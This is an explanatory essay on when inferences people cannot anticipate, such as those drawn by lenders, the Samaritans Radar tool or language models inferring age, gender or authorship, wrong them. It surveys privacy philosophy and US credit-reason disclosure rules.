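# When an AI may act on inferences that people could not anticipate

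## What counts as an inference a person could not anticipate

Banks, insurers, shops, public agencies and, more recently, AI assistants draw conclusions about people from the data they leave behind. Many of these conclusions surprise nobody. Every borrower knows that missed payments will count against them, for example, and most could say why. A lender might also look at the hour at which an applicant buys things online, because it has found that people who shop at three in the morning repay less often. The pattern may well be real, and some lenders do score this sort of behaviour. But the applicant had no reason to consider the time when she bought a pair of shoes. If the lender refuses her a loan because of the hour, she is likely to feel wronged in a way that a borrower with missed payments would not.

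The hour of purchase is a predictive correlate of default, meaning a fact about a person that makes another fact about them more likely, whether or not anyone knows why. A correlate becomes a proxy when decision-makers use it in place of something they want to know but cannot observe. Missed payments are also both a correlate and a proxy, so neither term explains what is odd about the second lender. The second lender makes an unanticipated inference, which is a conclusion about a person (the subject of the inference) drawn from signs that the person could not reasonably have known were informative or would be used in that way.

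### How weak signs add up

To find correlates, the builders of a statistical model collect records of many people whose outcomes they already know, such as who repaid a loan and who did not. A fitting procedure then gives each recorded fact a weight based on how much more often it appears in one group than in the other. The procedure works even when nobody can explain the difference and no single fact looks revealing.

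To see why, suppose that 5% of people have a trait, and that each sign in a set appears in 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. Suppose also that the signs are independent within each group, so that showing one makes a person no more likely to show another. The numbers below are for a population of a million.

| Signs present | People with the trait | People without it | Probability of the trait |
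|---|---|---|---|
| none checked | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5% |
| one | 15,000 | 95,000 | 14% |
| two | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| three | 1,350 | 950 | 59% |
| four | 405 | 95 | 81% |

Each sign triples the odds, so four signs raise them from 5:95 to 405:95. Someone who knew about one of the signs would rightly think it harmless, since about six in seven people who show it do not have the trait.

Only 405 of the 50,000 people with the trait in the example show all four signs, so a model needs many more than four signs before it can infer much about most people. Nearly a fifth of the people who show all four lack the trait, and a decision-maker who acts on the inference will treat them wrongly. The example also makes the strong assumption that the signs are independent. If late purchases, late logins and late messages all come from working night shifts, the second and third add almost nothing to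 the first, and anyone who multiplies the odds as if they were independent will be far too confident.

### From Facebook likes to ordinary conversation

In an early large-scale demonstration, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used Facebook likes, which are clicks showing approval of a page, a band or a brand, to predict personal traits. They studied 58,466 American volunteers, who had 170 likes each on average. They built a table with a row for every volunteer and a column for every like, compressed the columns into at most 100 summary dimensions, and fitted a regression from those dimensions to each trait. They then tested each regression on volunteers left out of the fitting.

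Some of the likes that predicted a trait were obviously related to it, and others were not. Liking curly fries or thunderstorms was associated with high scores on an intelligence test, and liking Harley-Davidson with low ones. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the study mentioned a page called "That Spider is More Scared Than U Are", which was associated with not smoking. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied mostly on popular likes, such as Britney Spears, that were each only moderately indicative. A man who avoided every gay page would have done little to keep his orientation private.

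The study's best-known figures are easy to misread because they measure how well the model compared pairs of people. Given one randomly chosen member of each group, it correctly distinguished gay from straight men 88% of the time, Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time, and African Americans from white Americans 95% of the time. Identifying the gay men in the whole sample is much harder, because only 4.3% of the men counted as gay. If a cut-off caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 13% of the others, which is roughly what a score of that quality allows, about four in five of the flagged men would be straight. The model predicted personality and intelligence less well, with correlations between predicted and measured scores of 0.43 at best.

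Kosinski and his colleagues needed data on thousands of people with known traits before they could predict the traits of someone new. A language model has already learned associations from its training text, and anyone can ask it to guess a stranger's traits. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which users described themselves, then asked an openly available model to infer country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1 that balances misses against false alarms, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. For half of the users whose gender or country it inferred correctly, the first 5% of the history was enough.

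The errors behind those scores were uneven across groups. When Zaman and Garimella read the model's stated reasons, they found stereotypes behind many of the guesses. The model took technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and contemporary interests as a sign of a young person. It classed half of the women as men and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. For age, it barely beat a conventional classifier, which scored 0.48. A woman of fifty who asks about 3D modelling software cannot foresee that her question bears on her age, or that it will make her seem younger.

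A few ordinary posts in a long history can reveal a person's traits. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) linked each inference about a user to the posts behind it, which were ordinary remarks about rent, deadlines or family. Their system succeeded for 87% of the traits in a synthetic benchmark that covered eight kinds, including income and occupation. It succeeded for 85% on real Reddit histories, where they tested only age and sex. The posts it cited made up about 3% of a typical user's history. Given only those posts, a model recovered the trait about half the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts.

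The evidence on health and personality is less settled. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from what people wrote. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 between a model's personality scores and those from a standard questionnaire. But the study had only 33 participants, and their conversations were guided to assess personality. A model would presumably do worse with only someone's requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

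Models can sometimes work out who a writer is, as well as what they are like. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used models with internet access to put names to pseudonymous accounts. By November 2026 the newest models could often do this without the internet. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given a single text at a time, named the author of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a machine-learning conference, and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. This ability depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data, and another recent model identified the author of none of 91 stories by unfamiliar writers. Most people have published too little for this to work on them. The experiments on age, gender and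 income did not require the writer to be well known, and they used models well behind the current best, so their figures probably understate what is now possible.

### What the subject cannot foresee or answer

The applicant who shopped at three in the morning might complain that she could not have known the hour was informative. There is direct evidence that people are bad at judging what such details reveal. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments, each of which let a language model infer one trait of the writer, and asked which traits the comment gave away. Participants spotted the right one 48% of the time, where random answers would have scored 40%. They did best on location and worst on occupation, which only 21% noticed. One comment said that turning 30 had been fine and that people respected the writer more for driving them around, from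 which the model could infer that the writer drove a taxi. Frequent users of chatbots did no better than other people.

Wang and her colleagues then told participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it to hide that trait. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. People can therefore fail to anticipate an inference even if they have heard that data can reveal almost anything, because that general knowledge doesn't tell them what to leave out. Most of these participants could not work it out even when they knew exactly what they were hiding. The comments were synthetic, which limits how far the numbers apply to real conversations. On the other hand, the participants knew they were in a privacy study, and few people are thinking about privacy when they type a question to an assistant.

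People may also complain that they could not foresee how an inference would be used, even if the inference itself was obvious. Everybody understands that buying prenatal vitamins suggests a pregnancy. Kosinski and his colleagues mention a large American retailer that predicted its customers' pregnancies from their shopping and sent them matching offers, and they point out that such offers could disclose a pregnancy to a family that would punish it. A customer may know that a cashier could guess she is pregnant from her basket and still have no reason to expect offers in the mail. An inference is unanticipated if the person could not foresee that it could be made, or could not foresee how it would be used.

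Whether a person can contest an inference is separate from whether she could foresee it. To contest it, she must be able to learn of it, answer it and have the outcome changed. An online service that guesses a user's age from login times relies on a sign few would expect, yet an adult whom it takes for a child can produce a passport. A borrower may know that missed payments will count against him and still get no hearing. Contestability depends largely on whether anyone can check the inferred claim against a fact now. The night-time shopper disputes the lender's conclusion that she will default, not the hour it correctly recorded, and no document that exists today can settle whether she will. Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) describes the worst combination, in which a person can neither foresee an inference nor contest it, when it refers to inferences that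 "cannot be predicted, understood, or refuted".

### Models that defy understanding and correlations that defy intuition

The word "understood" in that phrase covers two difficulties. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can work through them. Their test is whether a person could run the model in their head and predict how changing an input would affect the output. This gets harder with more variables, and harder still when a steady rise in one input makes the output rise and then fall, or jump.

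The night-time lender's rule passes this test easily, because a clerk could apply "Deduct points for purchases after midnight" by hand. But the rule lacks a sensible account of why it works, and Selbst and Barocas call a model with that defect nonintuitive. They avoid "counterintuitive" on purpose, because a counterintuitive finding contradicts an expectation, and here people have no expectation to contradict. They also distinguish both defects from secrecy, since a firm can hide a rule that is simple and sensible.

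The distinction matters because the usual remedy, an explanation of how the model reached its result, deals only with inscrutability. People ordinarily judge a rule by asking whether it makes sense to them. An applicant who is told that the hour of her purchases lowered her score knows the rule but cannot judge whether it is fair. Selbst and Barocas doubt that making lenders rely on causes instead of correlations would help, because the causes of human behaviour include mood, sleep and food and can be as strange as any correlation. Plausible explanations are also easy to invent. Late shopping might reflect night shifts, insomnia or impulsiveness, and a lender that settled on impulsiveness would make its rule sound reasonable without checking whether that was the reason.

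### Drawing, storing and acting

When someone asks an assistant for help with an email requesting sick leave, the model can plausibly guess at her job and how she gets on with her manager, though she has described neither. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate memory, which holds facts that users have stated, from inference, which goes beyond them. It also distinguishes between generating an inference, keeping it and passing it on. An assistant can hardly avoid making some such inferences, since the right tone for the email depends on them. Storing one goes further, because a note that she is often ill may affect an unrelated conversation months later. Acting on an inference means treating the person differently because of it, which a company can do without sharing the inference with anyone.

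People seem to object to some of these steps more than others. Monteiro and her colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. The users were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. They were fairly relaxed about the provider using the inferences, but much less so about advertisers and outside apps using them. The sample was small and everyone in it had agreed to have their chat histories analysed, so it does not represent the public. Still, their answers fit the case of the two lenders, where the applicant's grievance begins when the lender refuses her the loan.

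Even an accurate inference may not be a legitimate reason to treat someone differently. For example, an employer who correctly guesses that an applicant is pregnant still has no right to reject her because of it. Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore want companies to justify the data they use and the relevance of the inference to the decision, and to show that their method is reliable.

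## Samaritans Radar: does inferring from public posts violate privacy?

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and the Republic of Ireland, launched a free Twitter add-on called Samaritans Radar. It checked the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed against a list of words and phrases that might mean the writer was struggling to cope. When it found a match, it emailed the tweet to the subscriber with a link to advice on offering support. Samaritans says the purpose was to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet they had missed. Radar scanned tweets without notifying the people who wrote them or asking for their consent.

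By the next day Radar was scanning over 900,000 accounts, according to *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), a petition by the technology writer Adrian Short that gathered 1,253 supporters. Its main complaints were that anybody could subscribe, including a stalker or bully who wanted to know when a target was at a low point, and that people with mental health problems who relied on Twitter for support might censor themselves or leave, as some had already said they would. Twitter users could opt out, but only if they had heard of Radar, and the charity would then keep a record of them. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised a week later. It deleted the data and closed Radar permanently in March 2015.

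Radar used a far cruder method than the language models that can guess age or income from ordinary remarks. Someone who tweets that she can't go on knows that readers will think she is distressed. She has much less reason to expect that software will check everything she posts, label some of it as a sign of distress and email it to people she may barely know. The charity's use of Radar's inferences was therefore harder to anticipate than the inferences themselves, which affects how well the philosophical arguments fit the case.

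### Whether publishing something gives up the right to it

Samaritans argued in its FAQ that because Radar read only public tweets, "user privacy is not an issue". Its director of communications, quoted in Responsible Data's *Reflection Stories 2, Communication*, added that subscribers could see the tweets in the alerts anyway.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, find the same reasoning in Judith Jarvis Thomson's influential 1975 essay "The Right to Privacy". Thomson imagines someone who owns a picture and has a right that others do not look at it. In Thomson's view, the owner waives that right if she invites somebody to look, makes them look, or lets them look. She also waives it if she leaves the picture where a visitor would have to go to some trouble to avoid seeing it, or where nobody could know that it belonged to anyone, even if she left it there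 because she forgot it. Thomson does not discuss inferences, but Rumbold and Wilson think the same logic covers them. By that logic, someone who has waived her right over a school photograph has no grounds for complaint if a viewer works out which school she went to and how happy she was there.

This view has a practical advantage, because a visitor can see a picture lying on the table but cannot tell whether the owner meant to leave it there. Rumbold and Wilson accept that people often waive their right to privacy by publishing something, but deny that anyone can do so by accident. Waiving a right means releasing other people from a duty, and they think a person can do that only on purpose. An accident can at most make a duty impossible to carry out. The visitor cannot help seeing the picture, so his duty not to look at it lapses. But he can still keep its contents to himself, and the owner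 has not released him from that duty. Similarly, someone who cannot help hearing their neighbours' loud and very personal argument should try not to follow the details.

They then apply this reasoning to inferences with the example of Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To encourage people to donate DNA for research, she posts her genetic code online under her name, unaware that a specialist could find the disorder in it. A researcher finds it and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish only her DNA, so she has waived her right to privacy over her genetic code but not over her illness. On this account, the right to privacy still covers anything that a person did not know could be inferred from what she published and would not have wanted to make public.

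An awkward consequence of the argument is that if Annabel had instead chatted with Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he had set about deducing the disorder from her stories, he would have infringed her right even if he told nobody. Rumbold and Wilson accept this when the guesser knows that the person is trying to keep the fact private. But they add that nobody has a duty to avoid conclusions he can't help drawing, as when a friend who claims to have spent the summer training as a chef serves a bad coq au vin. They also exclude judgements of someone's character, which they do not regard as private information. And they think that infringing a right is sometimes justified, for example when someone tells his family that his sister has lost her job so that they can support her.

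### What a reader could reasonably expect

People who make an inference about someone usually do not know what that person meant to reveal. A rule against every inference that might reveal something private would forbid nearly all deliberate analysis of what people publish, which Rumbold and Wilson do not want. They borrow a limit from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who bases the right to privacy on people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. In their version, people must refrain from an inference only if they have reason to think that the information was once private and that its subject would want to keep it private. Brian has reason to think this about Annabel's disorder, but not about her eye colour, which her DNA also reveals.

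By this test, Rumbold and Wilson would allow software that detects flu from tweets, because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their symptoms are evidently relaxed about others knowing. They object to software that detects suicidal thoughts, because most people treat such thoughts as private. But the second reason for allowing flu detection also applies to many of the tweets that Radar looked for, since the people who posted them had written about their distress in public. Rumbold and Wilson describe a person who leaves a diary of suicidal thoughts where a loved one can find it, half hoping that they will, and admit that it is unclear whether she means to disclose them. Some tweets are surely like that diary. Their case against Radar is therefore strongest for a person whose distress shows only in a pattern she had not noticed, though software that searches for a list of keywords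 would rarely detect such a pattern.

Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, agrees with their verdict on Radar but not with their reasoning. Hanin argues that people can forfeit a right through carelessness, whatever they intended. Someone forfeits a privacy right when she knew or should have known of a risk to her privacy, failed to take reasonable precautions, and it would now unfairly burden others to act as though she still had the right. A couple who shout at each other beside an open window on a busy street have forfeited their privacy, because they could easily have closed the window. Hanin thinks Annabel has probably forfeited hers too, given the obvious risk in publishing DNA. But Hanin also thinks that forfeiting the right over a post does not mean forfeiting it over everything others could infer from the post, especially when the inference is sensitive and hard to predict.

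Most participants in the experiment by Wang and her colleagues could not hide what a comment revealed even when they knew what to hide. On Hanin's criteria, this counts heavily against the claim that people forfeit their right to privacy by carelessly posting ordinary remarks, since they neglected no reasonable precaution. On the other side, Mainz, whose own view comes below, notes that many people now know in general terms that companies draw inferences from what they share. But if that knowledge were enough to forfeit the right, anyone who posted anything would forfeit it over everything. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes a similar problem for the law. If nearly any data could reveal nearly anything, it would be hard to sustain rules that protect sensitive kinds of data more strictly than others.

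Hanin also objects to the test of reasonable expectation. In Rumbold and Wilson's example, an English villager passes on a photograph of an Orthodox Jewish woman's uncovered hair, unaware of the custom that makes it deeply private to her. They conclude at first that she has no complaint against him, but add that people should consider whether the subject may belong to a minority with different norms. Hanin replies that such care will often fail, and that this will mostly affect people with unusual preferences. He would say that the villager has blamelessly violated her right and perhaps owes her an apology. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz rely on a principle that counts against this view, that a right should create duties only on the basis of facts that people can in principle find out. That seems fair to a villager with one photograph, but an organisation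 that scans hundreds of thousands of accounts can be sure that many of the people it scans do not share the majority's expectations, and it can ask them.

### Legitimate facts and legitimate steps

Mainz (2022) gives the most direct defence of inference in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*. His Inference Principle holds that anyone who has obtained information legitimately can infer whatever she likes from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells his friend Tom that he is on dialysis. Smith doesn't know that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys, but Tom, a doctor, does, and concludes that Smith's kidneys are not working properly. It would be strange to accuse Tom of violating Smith's privacy, even if Smith would have preferred him not to know.

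Mainz thinks the same is true when a computer makes the inference. In Mainz's example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that people who own that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He then uses the model to infer how Jones votes, which Jones wanted to keep from him. Jones chose to tell Tim about the truck, and Tim obtained the rest of the data legitimately, so Mainz concludes that Tim has not violated Jones's right to privacy either.

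Both examples rest on the argument that a result cannot be objectionable if it came from an unobjectionable starting point by unobjectionable steps. Mainz takes this from Robert Nozick, who argued that a distribution of property is just if it came about from a just one through just transfers. But Nozick's transfers are just because the owner agrees to them, which weakens the analogy, since Jones never agreed to disclose his political views. He supplied one premise of the inference, and Tim found the other in data about strangers. Calling inference an unobjectionable step assumes what Rumbold and Wilson deny.

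Mainz has a stronger argument, which is that the opposing view demands too much of people. Suppose Tim knew the correlation before Jones moved in, and knew that he could not stop himself drawing the conclusion. Rumbold and Wilson would then seem to require him to look away from Jones's driveway and cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck. Mainz also questions their claim that nobody can waive a right by accident. If consent is a matter of what a person communicates, she can communicate it without meaning to. The objection about demands is persuasive for neighbours, who routinely draw such conclusions. It is less persuasive for Samaritans, which could have respected the privacy of the people posting by not building Radar.

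Mainz allows a potentially large exception in a footnote. Suppose Tom had asked Smith about his treatment knowing what he could infer from the answer, and knowing that Smith was unaware of this and would object. Tom would arguably have obtained the information by deception, and the principle would not cover him. A company that collects harmless-looking details to infer facts its customers would rather keep to themselves is in nearly the same position. The exception does not fit Samaritans, which used tweets that people had already written for other readers.

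### Guessing what is in the safe

Almost everyone in this debate, including Thomson, agrees that X-raying someone's locked safe to see what is inside would violate her privacy. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, asks whether inferring the contents from statistics is any better. A statistical inference has the form "most Fs are Gs, this is an F, so this is probably a G", and it leaves room for doubt that a direct look usually does not. Munch takes the main explanations of why X-raying the safe is wrong and checks whether they depend on that difference. One is that the person who looks may misuse what he finds. Another, from Marmor, is that the owner loses control over how she presents herself. A blackmailer who is 95% sure of a secret can do most of the harm that one who is certain can, and the owner loses much the same control. Munch concludes that there is no principled reason to treat the two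 methods differently, and that people have an interest in what he calls credal privacy, meaning privacy from other people's well-founded confidence as well as from their knowledge.

Mainz would reply that the cases differ in how each person got the information, since the person with the X-ray device starts by doing something illegitimate and Tim does not. But if the X-ray is illegitimate because of what it reveals, as Munch's argument suggests, this reply only restates the disagreement.

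The comparison applies only to strong inferences, and Radar's were probably weak. In 2014 the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs suggested that Radar was producing a very large number of false positives, as expected from a crude keyword search. Munch's argument would therefore have more force against a more accurate version of Radar, which would expose what people were trying to hide. An inaccurate detector commits a different wrong, because it mostly tells people's followers something false about them.

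Munch's more recent *Why the NSA didn’t diminish your privacy* offers a way to object to both. It proposes that every violation of the right to privacy can be described as an inquiry, which means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps to get it, whether or not they succeed. A woman who secretly reads a friend's diary violates the friend's right even if she misunderstands every page, and a man who hides a camera in someone's house does so even if he never watches the film. Buying an X-ray device is not yet an inquiry, even for someone who plans to use it. On this account Radar could violate privacy whether or not its guesses were right, because its makers had set it to check whether the author of each tweet was in distress. The account also suggests a difference between Mainz's two examples, though Munch does not draw it, because Tim goes looking for the information and Tom simply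 realises it when he hears the word "dialysis".

Munch offers inquiry only as a necessary condition for a violation, so even if Tim and Samaritans inquired, it does not follow that they did anything wrong. Lundgren (2026) rejects this condition in *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* and argues that an action can violate the right if it creates a substantial risk to someone's privacy. Munch had already objected that the reader of the diary violates her friend's right even if she reasons so badly that she has almost no chance of learning anything. In Radar's case, inquiry concerns the scanning, whereas the risk comes largely from sending the results to anyone who signed up.

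### Whether a belief can wrong someone

Mainz also thinks that inferences don't violate anyone's rights because he finds it very hard to believe that merely having a thought can do so, and Tom is only having a thought when he draws a conclusion about Smith. A person with racist thoughts violates nobody's rights until the thoughts lead him to discriminate. Thomson likewise held that one can violate a man's privacy by looking at or listening to him, but never simply by knowing something about him.

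Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about, which is known as doxastic wronging. As Mainz reports their position, the belief itself is the wrong, regardless of how the believer came to hold it or what he does next. Suppose a man receives a Radar alert about a colleague's post and decides from one bleak joke that she is unstable. On this view, he may already have wronged her, even if he never mentions it and treats her exactly as before. The view explains why people mind what others think of them even when those thoughts have no further consequences.

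*Don't Look* argues that privacy may sometimes require people to suspend judgement about each other's private affairs. Munch admits that this holds only if they have enough control over what they believe. People can't choose their beliefs as they choose their actions, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they cannot help. Mainz adds that this issue matters less when software draws the inference, since in his example the model does the reasoning and Tim only reads the result. Radar likewise matched keywords without forming beliefs about anyone. If it led to wrongs of this kind, they lay in what its subscribers came to believe, so someone who objected to having their posts scanned would need another argument.

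### The setting in which people share

Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy fits Radar better than most of these arguments because it does not start by sorting information into public and private. She holds that every social setting has norms about how information should flow. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the type of information, who its subject, sender and recipient are, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, friends tell each other intimate things on the understanding that neither will publish them. Nissenbaum calls respect for these norms contextual integrity and argues that people have a right to it even in public.

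This answers the charity's claim that subscribers could see the tweets anyway. The recipient was the same, but other parts of the flow had changed. A follower would ordinarily see a sad tweet among many others, often in a conversation, and could ignore it. Radar picked it out, attached an assessment of the author's mental health, and emailed it to the follower without the author's knowledge. Short made the same point in a petition objecting that Radar analysed public tweets to "create new data". The argument holds even if the author knew exactly how bleak her tweet sounded, whereas Rumbold and Wilson's argument is weaker in that case.

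However, the account depends on norms that can be violated, and people on a young platform may not agree on what those norms are. Responsible Data notes that users with very few followers often think of their public tweets as private, while a journalist with a large audience presumably would not. Rumbold and Wilson add that Samaritans may have understood the norms but mistakenly believed that users had waived them by posting in public.

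*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same idea to an AI agent that services a woman's loan and infers that she lives in a small town, although it collected only what she provided. The paper treats the inference as a new flow of information, which she did not start and could not have refused. It concedes that the duties it proposes for such agents work only if the inference is explicit enough for someone to find. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) measures how many private facts can be inferred from a person's public record. Such a measurement can warn people about what they have exposed, but the paper deliberately leaves aside Nissenbaum's question of whether inferring those facts breaks a norm.

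### If only acting on an inference can wrong someone

If Mainz is right that a person or program does not harm anyone's privacy merely by drawing a conclusion about her, several positions become weaker. Holmes may deduce whatever he likes about Annabel, a belief alone wrongs no one, and Munch's comparison with the safe no longer counts against the guess itself.

The objection to Radar's alerts still holds almost entirely, because sending one means treating the person who posted differently because of an inference. Brian still wrongs Annabel when he goes to the newspapers. Hanin thinks that even a person who has forfeited her privacy can complain if others spread what they learned in a way that causes gratuitous embarrassment or distress. Contextual integrity applies directly, since an alert is a flow of information. Mainz does not defend the alerts either. His principle permits inferring,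 but he says that Facebook may well act wrongly in how it uses its guesses about people's politics. Of these views, only Thomson's theory of waiver would imply that the alerts do not violate privacy, and even Thomson held that behaviour can be bad without violating a right.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about a version of Radar that scanned tweets and told nobody. Even that version might do harm. Short reports that people were already censoring themselves, and he thought that knowing the charity was analysing their tweets could be enough to make them do so. His is a campaigner's account, written four days after the launch, and the alerts no doubt also frightened people. But it suggests that inference can affect people who know about it before anyone acts on it.

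Focusing on how an inference is used also changes what protection people need. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that protection should extend to any decision that relies on an inferred description of someone. It gives the example of a job applicant who accepts that an employer's record of her career is accurate but disputes that it shows poor integrity. A right to correct the record would not help her. Someone whose tweet was flagged is in the same position, because she accepts that she wrote it and can only dispute what Radar inferred from it. She had no chance to do so because Radar never notified her of the alert.

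Samaritans could still argue that preventing suicide justified the alerts, even if they infringed people's rights. Rumbold and Wilson allow for such justifications in principle, and saving a life is about as strong a reason as there is. But there was little evidence that Radar would save lives. Samaritans cites a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of tweets from users at risk and actual suicide rates. That does not show that a keyword search can identify a person in danger, or that emailing one of her followers would help her. Data protection law at the time similarly allowed processing that was necessary to protect someone's vital interests. Information Rights and Wrongs quotes the UK regulator's guidance that this meant matters of life or death, such as giving a patient's history to an emergency department after a serious accident.

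Short's petition proposed that Radar should monitor only people who had explicitly opted in. That would meet most of the objections about consent, since even Rumbold and Wilson agree that people can waive their privacy on purpose. Anyone who opted in could also choose which followers received the alerts, which would keep the alerts from a bully. But some of the people in most danger would never sign up.

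## Loans scored on online behaviour: is it enough to give reasons afterwards?

The lender that marks people down for shopping at night closely resembles a German online furniture shop. In 2015 the shop began using the time of an order and the customer's device and typing habits to decide whether to let the customer pay after delivery. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 270,399 of the shop's purchases to see how well these signs predict who will fail to pay.

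The shop's refusals had mild consequences, since a customer could still pay in advance. A bank that used the same signs might refuse someone a loan for a car or a business. US law does not forbid a bank from using a factor merely because it is strange, but it requires the bank to tell the applicant afterwards which factors counted against her.

### What ten signs revealed about furniture buyers

The purchases date from October 2015 to December 2016 and averaged about €320. Customers had 14 days to pay. If they ignored three reminders, the shop passed the debt to a collection agency, and Berg and colleagues counted this as a default. They had ten facts about each customer: her type of device, its operating system, her email provider, how she reached the site, whether she blocked tracking, the time of day, whether her email address contained her name, whether it contained a number, whether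 she mistyped it, and whether she wrote her name and address without capitals.

| Customers with a credit bureau score | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| Ordered from a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| Ordered from a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| Used T-Online, a paid email service | 0.51% |
| Used Yahoo email | 1.96% |
| Ordered between midnight and 6 am | 1.97% |
| Mistyped their email address | 5.09% |

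Each sign was weak on its own. For every night-time customer who defaulted, about fifty paid. But the signs were mostly independent of one another, so they were more useful together. Given one customer who paid and one who defaulted, a model using all ten signs identified the defaulter 69.6% of the time. The figure was 68.3% for the score that the shop bought from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. Using both raised it to 73.6%, because the two scores had little in common. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point when the researchers tested the models on customers whose data they had not used to fit them. In the 2020 version, Berg and colleagues claim only that the signs "match" the bureau score, which is the safer reading of a gap of 1.3 points.

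Some customers benefited from this. The shop had judged larger orders by the bureau score alone. After it added the ten signs, it accepted slightly more of these customers (40.1%, up from 39.0%), and their default rate fell from 3.62% to 2.33%. People with poor bureau scores and reassuring online habits could now pay later, while some people with middling scores and worrying habits no longer could. The signs also predicted default about as well for the 6% of customers who had no bureau score. The shop had been judging some of those people by their neighbourhood, which is hardly fairer. A ban on such signs would therefore have hurt some customers and protected others.

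Berg and colleagues suggest that an iPhone indicates a high income and that the hour of purchase indicates self-control. Other researchers had already found that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income. The link between the hour and self-control is a guess, and Berg and colleagues admit that the hour is harder to connect with a person's finances.

### From pawn shops to bank statements

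American lenders were already judging customers by unexpected signs before this study. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a credit card company, CompuCredit, had cut customers' credit limits for shopping at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. By 2018, Berg and colleagues could list several firms that had publicly said they used digital footprints in lending, including ZestFinance and Earnest in the United States, Kreditech in emerging markets, and a group of Chinese lenders.

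Lenders rarely publish the variables in their models, so it is hard to know how many score a borrower's email address or sleeping hours in 2026. The new data that the American industry promotes most openly is financial. In June 2025, FICO, whose credit scores are the most widely used in the United States, announced scores that count buy-now-pay-later loans. Lenders also look at money going in and out of an applicant's bank account. Federal regulators have said that such cash-flow data may carry lower risks than other alternative data because it relates directly to how people manage their money. A refusal based on it is also much easier to explain to the applicant. The German study shows what a lender can learn from online habits, but it does not show that most lenders now use them.

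### The duty to give the actual reason

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and since 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for most of them.

A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant within 30 days of receiving everything it needs to decide. It must also send her an adverse action notice with the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, or tell her that she can ask for them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms for a particular customer. A lender cannot meet this duty by saying that the person fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

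The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender that uses a scoring system to disclose the factors it actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness "may not be clear to the applicant". It gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can state "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

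The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023) applied these rules to newer data. The bureau warned that consumers may not anticipate that data from outside their application or credit file could be a principal reason for a decision. Many lenders rely on a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, and the bureau said they could not simply tick the nearest one. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

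On 12 May 2025, the bureau withdrew the circular and an earlier one on lenders that do not understand their own models (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final. According to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the documents.

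The withdrawal did not end the duty, because the circular only interpreted Regulation B and its commentary. But lenders and courts now lack current guidance from the bureau on how specific a reason must be, so a lender could more easily argue that "purchasing history" is enough.

### Factors that disadvantage a group

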